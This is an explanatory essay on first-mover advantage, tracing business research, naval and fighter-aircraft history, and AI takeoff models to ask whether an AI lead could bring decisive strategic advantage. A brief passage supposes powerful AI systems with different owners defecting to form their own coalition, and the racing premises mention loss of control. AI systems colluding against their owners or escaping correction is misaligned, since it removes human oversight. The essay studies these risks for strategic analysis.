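# First-Mover Advantage in Transformative Technology: When a Lead Lasts and How Racing Changes Its Value

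## What it means to be first, to lead and to stay ahead

First-mover advantage is any benefit, lasting or not, that a party gains from being the first to develop or use a technology. The term comes from business research. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that the first firm into a market could expect to keep it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. In 1988 the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularised the phrase in a literature review, in which they also asked for proof that the benefit existed.

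Strategists and philosophers have since asked the same question about technologies that could shift the balance of power between states, such as the atomic bomb and, in most of the recent literature, artificial intelligence (AI). The answer matters more for these technologies. If the first developer gains lasting power over everyone else, each party has a reason to race. But a developer that makes sacrifices to finish sooner gains little or nothing from them if its lead soon fades or it loses control of the technology.

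### First in what?

Lieberman (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, defines first-mover advantage in business as the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early. In principle this benefit is economic profit, but many studies use market share or survival because they are easier to measure. Even in business, "first" can mean different things. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, point out that one firm may be the first to produce a technology, another the first to sell a product that uses it, and a third the first to build up a market for that product. By convention, the first mover is usually the first firm to enter the market with a commercial product.

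Who counts as first also depends on how widely the market is defined. Some researchers class Xerox as a follower because other firms sold copiers before it, while Lieberman and Montgomery class it as a pioneer because it opened the market for plain-paper copiers. Similar disputes could arise over AI. One laboratory may be the first to train a system with a certain ability, another the first to bring such a system to millions of users, and a government the first to build one into its armed forces. There is no reason to expect the same reward for all three.

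### Lead time and capability gap

The party that is ahead in a technology is the leader, and any party behind it is a follower. Lead time and the capability gap both measure how far behind a follower is. Lead time is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment.

The same lead time can mean a tiny gap in capability or an enormous one. Suppose capability is a single number that doubles at a steady rate, and the follower takes the same path as the leader exactly one year later. The gap then depends entirely on the doubling time.

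| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 3 months | 16 |
| 1 month | 4,096 |

In the top row the leader has an edge of 7 per cent, which a follower could perhaps offset with more money or more people. In the bottom row the leader and follower are hardly using the same technology. The table illustrates only the arithmetic, because real capabilities do not fit on one scale, and a system that scores sixteen times higher on some measure may not be sixteen times more useful.

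A gap can also widen while the lead time stays the same. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate one after the other up the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. Kokotajlo wrote the piece to correct his own earlier argument, which went wrong because it treated the gap and the lead time as the same measure.

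For most purposes, the size of a lead matters more than who gets there first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues this about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States would not automatically gain supremacy by crossing some threshold a week before China. If Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its power, whoever reaches ASI first.

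### Diffusion

Leads shrink mainly through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developer to others by publication, trade, imitation, hiring or theft. Lieberman and Montgomery list some of the channels between firms: employees change jobs, researchers publish, customers talk, and competitors take products apart or tour plants.

Diffusion takes time even when nobody tries to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea and putting it to work takes effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a time even though anyone is free to use the idea. A follower must also be able to absorb what it copies. Bostrom gives this as one reason why firms do original research and publish it, since the work keeps their staff skilled enough to use the discoveries of others. A leaked design is much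 more useful to a rival with experienced engineers and suitable factories than to one without them, so a leader's lead can be much longer over some followers than over others.

### Being ahead and being impossible to catch

People who talk of "winning" a technology often fail to distinguish between being first, being ahead now and being impossible to catch. Google, Microsoft and Facebook are among the most successful companies in the world, yet UCLA Anderson Review counts all of them as followers because other firms entered their markets first. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer, a machine smaller and cheaper than a mainframe, and prospered until personal computers displaced minicomputers and the firm failed. It was first and stayed ahead for years, but it was never impossible to catch, and people could not have told this from its sales in a good year. Lieberman and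 Montgomery use the case to show that a follower can overtake a pioneer with a better substitute instead of an imitation.

"Ultimately, all advantages erode," they write. This finding is about firms, and an ordinary firm cannot ban its competitors. The strongest claims about transformative technology are about a leader that could do something like that.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

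In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could come to dictate the future. He calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it is called the takeoff, and Bostrom thinks a faster takeoff would make such an advantage more likely.

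The definition is very hard to meet. EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from every present or future attack. Two nuclear-armed states can each devastate the other without being able to give it orders. Far greater strength does not guarantee obedience either. In an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the political outcomes it fought for. A lead that does not meet the definition can still bring lesser advantages, such as a better bargaining position or better odds in a war.

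Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what others have at the same time. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might count for little today, as the EA Forum entry says, because everyone else has advanced too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, illustrates this with rough numbers on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player rated 400 points above another should win about 90 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, guesses that the Germany of 1939, sent back in time, would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Nobody can test that figure, but Germany had no such margin over the world of 1939 and lost the war.

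A decisive advantage has to hold against everyone who would resist. According to Kokotajlo, any great power in 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had stood aside. They would not have, so none had a decisive advantage, however much stronger it was than any one colony.

Kokotajlo writes in his later review that the holder of the advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world with them, although historians can debate whether it could have. Kokotajlo expected that a human project with a reliably obedient AI might likewise decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

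If a party fully uses a decisive strategic advantage, the result is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which every party would gain from joint restraint but none dares to hold back alone.

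A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, or a moral code so widely accepted that its followers enforce it on one another. It can therefore arise without a winner, through agreement or a gradual convergence of values. It can also arise through a race, when an agency with a decisive technological lead uses that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thinks that a singleton of some kind is more likely than not in the long run, and that it might be permanently stable. That stability would be dangerous if the singleton turned out badly, because it would have no neighbours. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours can overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas can come in from abroad.

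### Who holds the copies

So far the leader has been a single party with technology that others lack, but powerful technologies seldom stay exclusive to one party. Grace points out that the running copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties may control different copies. The program would dominate the economy as electricity does, without giving anyone command over anyone else. Grace regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies.

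Commercial incentives also encourage the spread of a technology. A technology is more useful the more widely people apply it, so a small group that invents one generally does better by selling or leasing it than by keeping it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, considers this the normal pattern and concludes that anyone who predicts a decisive advantage from AI needs to explain why AI is unusual. Grace gives the example of writing, whose inventor might have realised that it would make learning much faster, but would still have been foolish to keep it to themselves in an attempt to seize power alone. An AI company might similarly sell versions of its system to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals, so that its product would be everywhere, acting on behalf of much of society.

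Grace's point holds only as long as the copies serve their owners. In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes a future in which powerful AI systems with different owners defect and form their own coalition. If that happened, wide human ownership of the technology would no longer mean that power was widely spread.

### The argument for racing

The case for being first became prominent in AI policy in 2024. Mateusz traces this mainly to two essays: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic. Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" and Amodei of "robust military superiority", and Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". A US congressional commission then recommended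 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AI with human-level general ability before China.

Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Someone gains a real lead. This is false if several parties reach the same capability at nearly the same time, or if the apparent leader is ahead only in something that confers no power.
2. The lead persists or grows. This is false if diffusion, or a better method that a follower finds for itself, closes the gap before the leader can make use of it.
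3. The lead converts into power over rivals who respond. This is false if those rivals can deter the leader, ally against it or sabotage its work, or if copies of the technology end up in many hands.
4. The winner controls what it built. This is false if there is a loss of control, in which the technology acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can correct it.
5. Competing for the lead does not undermine the other four premises. This is false if the race provokes rivals into greater efforts, theft or attack, or if it drives developers to skip the work that would have kept the technology under control.

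The full conclusion, that the winner of the race will be able to shape the future as it wishes, requires all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. More modest conclusions do not require all five. For example, a firm that loses its lead after five years may have made a fortune by then, and a state can gain better bargaining terms without dominating anyone.

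Mateusz treats the claim that the winner's rule would be good for anyone else as a separate thesis. Mateusz also warns against judging a race by whether one's own side would finish ahead of its rival, as advocates of racing tend to do. A state deciding whether to start a race has to compare racing with its other policies, because it can finish well ahead and still be worse off than if neither side had raced.

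## Why some pioneers keep their lead and others lose it

The argument for racing assumes that a lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it. Business researchers have tested this far more often than anyone else, because every market has a first entrant and many of them left records. There are fewer cases involving states, but they are more relevant, because a rival state has stronger reasons to catch up than a rival company does and faces fewer laws against stealing technology.

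### What protects a pioneer

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), the review that popularised the phrase, attributes the benefit of being first to technological leadership, the pre-emption of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face when they switch suppliers.

A firm has technological leadership when it can make a product that others cannot, or make one more cheaply than they can. Patents, secrecy and the learning curve (the fall in unit cost as a producer gains experience) protect this lead. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung first spent heavily on building its skills in memory chips, then entered one generation of chips after another ahead of its rivals. Early in each generation, it had a dominant market share and faced little price competition, and it invested the profits in the next generation.

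Patents often protect less than their owners hope. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's cost, and that they had duplicated 60 per cent of such innovations within four years. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) reports that industry surveys found that learning and lead time typically mattered more than patents.

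A pioneer can also take scarce assets before anyone else wants them, such as ore deposits, good sites or a place in customers' minds. A study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, found that the first chains kept an advantage with shoppers even after the shops had become very similar. However, Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* concludes that such pre-emption seldom brings a large advantage in practice.

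Switching costs are whatever a buyer loses by changing supplier. A company that has trained its staff on one firm's software must pay to retrain them if it switches to another's. Airlines create switching costs deliberately through frequent-flyer schemes, since a passenger who moves to another airline starts again with no points.

In 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each customer as others adopt it. These effects can also hurt a pioneer. The American broadcaster CBS introduced a colour television system that was incompatible with existing black-and-white sets and broadcasts. Colour television became popular only after RCA introduced a compatible system.

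### What followers gain by waiting

Montgomery and Lieberman list three advantages for pioneers and four for followers. The simplest follower advantage is free-riding. The pioneer pays for research, for educating buyers and for whatever infrastructure the market needs, and followers use the results. The Japanese company Matsushita, nicknamed *maneshita denki* ("electronics that have been copied"), generally let Sony innovate and then competed through its strengths in manufacturing and marketing.

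Followers also learn from the pioneer which technical approach works and whether anyone will buy the product. EMI, a minor player in medical imaging, introduced the first commercially viable CAT scanner in 1972, and showed General Electric that hospitals would buy one. General Electric overtook EMI in 1977, and EMI left the market two years later. Foss (2007), in *Why the Strong May Be Late*, asks why the established firms let EMI go first, and notes that the usual explanations are that such firms fail to see the opportunity or are committed to their existing products. Waiting can also be sensible. A large firm with factories and a sales force risks a lot by committing them to the wrong design, and it can grow quickly once the right one is clear.

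A technological discontinuity gives followers a new way into the market. Docutel pioneered the automatic teller machine, but when banks began to need electronic funds transfer, computer systems displaced Docutel's machines, and the firm was no longer a major competitor.

The last of the four is incumbent inertia. A successful pioneer may have money tied up in old factories and equipment, fear that a new product will take sales from its existing one, or be slow to reorganise. American Viscose failed to recognise that polyester could replace the rayon it made. Inertia is sometimes sensible, because a firm that can earn more elsewhere may do best to collect the profits from its old business while letting it decline.

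So many mechanisms work in opposite directions that almost any outcome can easily be explained afterward. Determining which mechanisms are usually stronger requires data on how pioneers have fared.

### How many pioneers survived

Until the early 1990s, most of the data favoured pioneers. Several studies used PIMS, a database built from businesses' reports about themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* gives typical market shares of around 30 per cent for pioneers, 19 per cent for early followers and 13 per cent for late entrants.

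Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that these figures were misleading. PIMS left out businesses that had not survived. It relied on one informant per business to say when it had entered the market, and newer employees might not know. It also defined a pioneer loosely, as "one of the pioneers", and 52 per cent of the businesses described themselves that way. If the true pioneer fails and is forgotten, people at the successful firm that came next can easily remember their own firm as the first.

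To avoid relying on such memories, Golder and Tellis consulted what people wrote when each market was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to analyse about 500 brands in 50 product categories. One example shows why the date of a source matters. In the 1960s the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, a description from which a modern reader would guess McDonald's.

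Fourteen of the categories, including flour, soap and beer, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. In the other 36, Golder and Tellis found that 17 pioneers, or 47 per cent, had failed, meaning they had stopped selling in the category under their original brand name. The mean market share was 10 per cent for all pioneers and 19 per cent for the survivors. Leaving out failed pioneers therefore explains about half of the gap between 10 per cent and the 30 per cent reported in earlier work. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to earlier studies mistaking later entrants for pioneers.

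The pioneers usually led their markets only briefly. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. The mean was 12, because a few led for much longer. Pioneers of durable goods, where technology changed more, failed more than twice as often as pioneers of goods such as food and detergent.

Some market leads do last for decades. In 1983 the trade paper *Advertising Age* found that 19 of the 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 still did. Researchers had often cited this list as evidence for the advantage of pioneering, but many of the brands on it had not been first to market. Kodak entered the camera market in 1888, almost half a century after the daguerreotype, and Hershey began selling chocolate 61 years after Whitman's.

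Golder and Tellis also followed the firms that led each market during its early growth. These early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and did much better.

| Outcome in 36 categories | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Mean market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or again the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The comparison favors early leaders because a firm had to be leading a growing market to count as one, which excludes every follower that entered at the same time and failed. The table is good evidence that a lead won during a market's growth tends to last. It does not show whether a firm should enter early or late, because a firm that decides to wait does not know that it will become one of the winners.

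### Disputes over the numbers

Lieberman and Montgomery objected that the first seller in a broad category often sold something quite different from the product that later succeeded. The disagreement over Xerox arose because Golder and Tellis counted 3M's Thermofax, which needed coated paper, as the pioneer of copying machines. Golder and Tellis defended their broad categories by arguing that if researchers can narrow a category whenever they like, they can call any leader the pioneer of its own niche, making pioneer advantage impossible to disprove. They added that pioneers did no better in their narrower categories, such as light beer and diet cola.

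Both sides have a point, and no rule settles how different a product must be before it starts a new market.

A more serious weakness of the 47 per cent failure rate is that it lacks a proper comparison. Some of the pioneers had entered their markets in the nineteenth century, and most firms of any kind fail over such a long period. In a 2002 study of industrial goods, *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?*, William Robinson and Sungwook Min found that 66 per cent of 167 pioneers survived for ten years, against 48 per cent of 267 early followers. The two results are compatible, because pioneers can fail often and still survive at a higher rate than early followers.

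This advantage seems to depend on how new the product is. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue doctoral dissertation that Robinson supervised, separates incremental innovations from "really new" products. The 184 pioneers of incremental innovations had significantly higher survival rates than the 298 early followers, but the 55 pioneers of really new products did not outlive the 101 early followers. The second group is small, so a modest advantage could have escaped notice. Still, its result is the more relevant one here, because a transformative technology is really new by any definition.

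Whether a study finds a first-mover advantage also depends heavily on how it measures success. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined 90 tests from 22 studies to estimate how a test's methods affected its chance of a positive result. Lieberman and Montgomery report that the chance was 99 per cent when a test used market share as its measure, selected particular industries, ignored differences in firms' abilities and left out firms that had died. It was 8 per cent when a test did none of these things. The use of market share had an exceptionally strong effect. Leaving out dead firms had no significant effect of its own in this analysis, though it accounts for half the gap in Golder and Tellis's data.

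Pioneers look less successful when measured by profit than by market share. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that being first to market brought higher profits for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Pioneers kept their advantage with customers, but their costs were higher on average and eventually outweighed it. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that some of the failed pioneers they studied may have earned a good return before they disappeared.

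Even a sound correlation would not prove that being first caused the success, because a firm's skill may lead it both to enter first and to prosper. Lieberman himself is now doubtful about pioneering. He told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well," although he thinks being first is better in some circumstances.

### Armed forces that have to reorganise

Technological leadership and inertia matter to states much as they do to firms, but states can't use customer loyalty programs to hold back their rivals. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that a leading state's rivals will catch up. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they save money and avoid mistakes by copying the leader.

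In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a military innovation takes more than copying the hardware. How fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial demand depends on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational demand depends on how far armed forces must change their recruitment, training, careers and ideas about how to fight. Horowitz expects this change to be easier for forces that spend on experiments, define their main task broadly and are too young to have accumulated many opponents of change.

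If an innovation requires little money and little organisational change, it spreads quickly and the pioneer gains little. If it requires a lot of money but little organisational change, rich states can follow and the existing powers tend to keep their rank. Innovations that require major organisational change are more dangerous to the leader, because a rich and successful navy may be the least willing to rebuild itself.

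The aircraft carrier made both demands. Britain took the lead in 1918, when the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. But that same year Britain put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders cared more about bombers, and the navy did not fully regain control of them until 1939. British admirals mostly expected carriers to support battleships by scouting and by slowing enemy ships so that the battleships could sink them.

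The United States and Japan started later than Britain but made bigger changes to their navies. The US Navy set up its own aviation bureau in 1921, and a law of 1926 reserved the command of carriers for officers with aviation training, so an ambitious officer could make a career in flying. The navy used war games and exercises at sea to work out how to launch many aircraft at once. In Japan, a mission of British instructors arrived in 1921 to train naval pilots. By December 1941 Japan could send six carriers together against Pearl Harbor, which the Royal Navy could not have done. Britain had lost its lead in a technology it had invented, even though its rivals had no secret knowledge that it lacked.

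The later history of aircraft carriers supports a more hopeful view of leads. After 1945 the United States had both the ships and the organisation to use them, and for decades almost no other country followed. The Soviet Union could afford large ships but never built a carrier force of the American kind. Horowitz explains such cases by arguing that a state that cannot adopt an innovation can ally with one that has, or look for a way to counter it. The Soviet navy countered carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The American lead in carriers therefore lasted, but its value against a serious opponent was less certain.

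### Weapons too complex to copy

Horowitz writes that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, think this was true a century ago but no longer holds for the most advanced weapons. They argue that a latecomer benefits from imitation only if it can easily build the necessary industry and get the pioneer's know-how in time, and that both have become harder as weapons have grown more complex.

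Their main comparison is between two challengers, Germany and China. Britain made every older battleship obsolete, including its own, when it commissioned HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first ship of the same type less than three years later, in October 1909. China took longer to answer the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged that China was still struggling to match the F-22, despite a globalised economy and a huge campaign of cyber espionage.

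Part of the difference between the two cases is that more could go wrong in the later one. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-22 on 1.7 million. Tolerances also became tighter. Three screw heads that protrude by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

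As a result, skill in civilian industry no longer carries over to weapons production as it once did. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, a carmaker, was delivering an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Japan was a world leader in high technology by the 1980s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, cost at least twice as much to produce and was no better.

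Much of the know-how is also tacit, which means it lies in the experience of people who have worked together and cannot easily be written down. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing, for example, may see at once that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why.

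Even a rival that steals technical information may be unable to use it. With help from an American spy ring, the Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets the milling machines and controllers they needed, in breach of Western export rules. US officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

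Those later events fit an objection by Robert Farley in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argues that governments impose export controls because technical difficulty alone does not stop a technology from spreading, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states can buy what they cannot make. The American lead in fighters may therefore depend a good deal on American law and diplomacy.

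In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli named jet engines and aerospace software as China's weak points. China has since fitted the J-20 with its own engines, and in December 2024 observers photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. The evidence suggests that a lead in exceptionally complex machines can last a decade or more, which is far longer than Britain's lead with the Dreadnought but far from permanent. Leads in other technologies won't necessarily last as long. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy whole.

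### Inventing a technology and using it widely

Battleships and fighters are single products, whereas general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, keep improving and find uses in almost every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the state that gained most from such a technology was the one that put it to use across its whole economy, which took decades. He thinks historians of great powers have paid too much attention to who invented these technologies or dominated the new industries around them.

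Ding's account of the years from 1870 to 1914 is the clearest illustration. Germany led in new science-based industries but did not come out ahead overall. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercial synthetic dye in 1856, but German firms took over the industry and by 1914 made most of the world's dyes. This lasting lead was in only one sector, and the wider benefits of industrial chemistry mostly came later.

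The United States excelled at using machine tools to make interchangeable parts, though it had invented neither. British engineers had built many of the early machine tools, and French gunsmiths had made muskets with interchangeable parts in the eighteenth century. American manufacturers spread these methods from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. In Gilli and Gilli's account of this process, factories in very different trades could use the same machine tools, and a bicycle maker's skills were good preparation for making cars.

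Ding attributes America's success to its supply of competent engineers. Germany had the more distinguished scientists, but American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers for ordinary industrial work, and common standards for parts such as screws let one workshop use what another had learned. In Ding's account, the resulting broad growth in productivity carried the United States past Britain to economic leadership.

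The theory is a limited guide to first-mover advantage because it rests on a handful of industrial revolutions. Which technology counts as the important general-purpose one in each period is also a judgement made with hindsight, much like the boundaries of a market in the dispute over Xerox. And the theory concerns economic strength over a generation or two, whereas a state could win a war with a new weapon before the technology behind it had spread to industries such as bicycle making. Still, the history undermines the idea that inventing a general-purpose technology secures its benefits. Rivals who could read about interchangeable parts still needed decades to train the people who could use them throughout the economy.

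### Conditions under which leads have lasted

Several conditions seem to have helped leading firms and states stay ahead. None guarantees a lasting lead, and some of the evidence comes only from firms.

- Rivals could not easily copy the know-how or buy it from someone else. This protected American stealth aircraft for longer than secrecy could have done, while the Soviet purchase of milling machines shows how one willing seller can remove the protection.
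- The technology changed slowly, or the leader also led the change. The management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers do best in markets that evolve slowly and see no major technical advances. European mobile operators that had pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung avoided this by being first again.
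- The first serious rival was slow to arrive. A longer period alone in the market increases a pioneer's later share. Such periods have become much shorter: in a study of 46 major innovations, competitors took nearly 33 years on average to enter at the start of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.
- Users had a reason to stay. Switching costs and network effects have both provided one, provided that the pioneer's product worked with what people already owned.
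- The other things the technology needed were ready. Makers of the optical tools that print circuits on chips failed with new generations of tools when the masks and light-sensitive coatings, which other firms supplied, still had technical problems.
- The leader had the skill and money to exploit its start and kept spending. Franco et al. (2009) argue that a pioneer's gains are likely to depend on its technological competence. Gillette held on to the market for safety razors by replacing its own successful products before anyone else could.
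- The leader had reorganised itself around the technology and its rivals had not. The US Navy met this condition with carriers after the Royal Navy had failed to.
- For general-purpose technologies, many people outside the inventing firm or laboratory knew how to use them. A rival can copy a design much faster than it can train a generation of engineers.

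## How the pace of progress changes what a head start is worth

In ordinary markets, fast technical change tends to hurt pioneers, because each new generation of a product gives followers another chance to enter the market. Bostrom expects the opposite with AI. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that the faster AI improves after reaching human level, the more likely it is that one project will get far ahead of all the others. He compares the length of the leader's head start over its nearest follower with the duration of the takeoff.

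### How far apart past rivals were

Bostrom judged how large a lead is plausible by looking at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First to have it | Approximate gap to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
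| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

He concludes that strategically important projects typically finish a few months to a few years apart. He admits that the figures are rough, because they depend on a judgment about when the follower matched the leader. For example, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, less than a year after the first American hydrogen bomb test. The 36-month figure instead measures the gap to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew most of its power from fusion. Six races between the same two superpowers are also a small sample, and other countries took longer. Britain did not have a fission bomb until 1952, and France until 1960.

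Technological leads once lasted far longer. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans took until the eighteenth century to master porcelain, which Chinese potters were making by about AD 600. Bostrom thinks leads have shortened because knowledge now travels faster. His closest parallel to AI is public-key cryptography, a mathematical invention that lets strangers exchange secret messages and needed no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of its main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. An idea alone can therefore give a lead of several years if its discoverers keep it secret.

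Bostrom doubted that gaps would shrink to nothing. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a follower that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to change course, even if it can watch the leader closely. More competitors make a close finish more likely, but he expected only a handful of serious ones. The leading AI companies may be closer together than the competitors in his examples. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, put the leader's rivals three to nine months behind, but the group later estimated the lead among top American companies at zero to two months.

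### Whether the takeoff is shorter than the lead

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. None of his six gaps was as short as a few days, so in a fast takeoff the first project would almost certainly finish before the second had started. In a slow takeoff, even a five-year lead is a small part of the total time, and several projects would probably go through the takeoff at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

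One project can end up far ahead of another even if their takeoffs overlap. In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader enters it six months before the follower. The leader's AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Progress then speeds up, and the AI needs only three more months to become vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. By then the follower is six months into its own takeoff, three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage at that point, which it could make permanent by disabling the competing projects.

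He bases his expectation of a fast or moderate takeoff on a formula. The rate at which a system improves equals the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Effort should rise as early success attracts money and researchers, and later as the AI takes over the work. The difficulty might fall at the same time, since the developers of a human-level program could run it on many more computers or let it read everything on the internet.

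Part of this case is out of date. Developers already train their systems on much of the internet and run them on very expensive computers, so a system that reached human level would have less left to gain from either. But the idea that AI could speed up its own development has become more prominent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that better software alone could compress years of AI progress into months or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI research labour could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that others expect the path from human-level to substantially superhuman AI to take years. Most of these forecasts describe what Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff, the case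 in which the length of the lead matters most.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

When growth is steady, the last few months of a takeoff do not matter much more than the first few. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader *L* months ahead on the same path is always 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as capable as the follower. For a six-month lead, the multiple is 1.26 if the doubling time is 18 months and 64 if it is one month.

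Now suppose that growth accelerates so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so capability mathematically becomes infinite on a particular date. If the leader is *r* months from its date, a follower *L* months behind is *r* + *L* months from its own. Capability is inversely proportional to the time left, so the leader's multiple is 1 + *L*/*r*. For a six-month lead, the multiple grows as follows.

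| Time before the leader's date | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 |
| 1 day | 184 |

There is no upper limit, because *r* can be arbitrarily small. Two years before the end, an observer would see two projects of nearly equal ability and might reasonably conclude that neither could dominate the other.

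Bostrom gives a model that behaves in much the same way. At first, a constant amount of human effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the humans do, and its contribution then grows with its capability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level just under 18 months after the crossover, and the equation gives an infinite value at 18 months. A leader six months ahead on this path would be 1.26 times as capable as the follower when it reached the crossover, and about 8 times as capable a month before the 18-month point.

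Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes an extreme case of fast progress, in which China is six months ahead of the US one night and has fusion power and starships by the next morning. The post is sceptical of this scenario because computing power often limits progress in current AI, and a program cannot quickly invent more of it. Bostrom accepts that real growth would slow as it neared physical limits, if not before.

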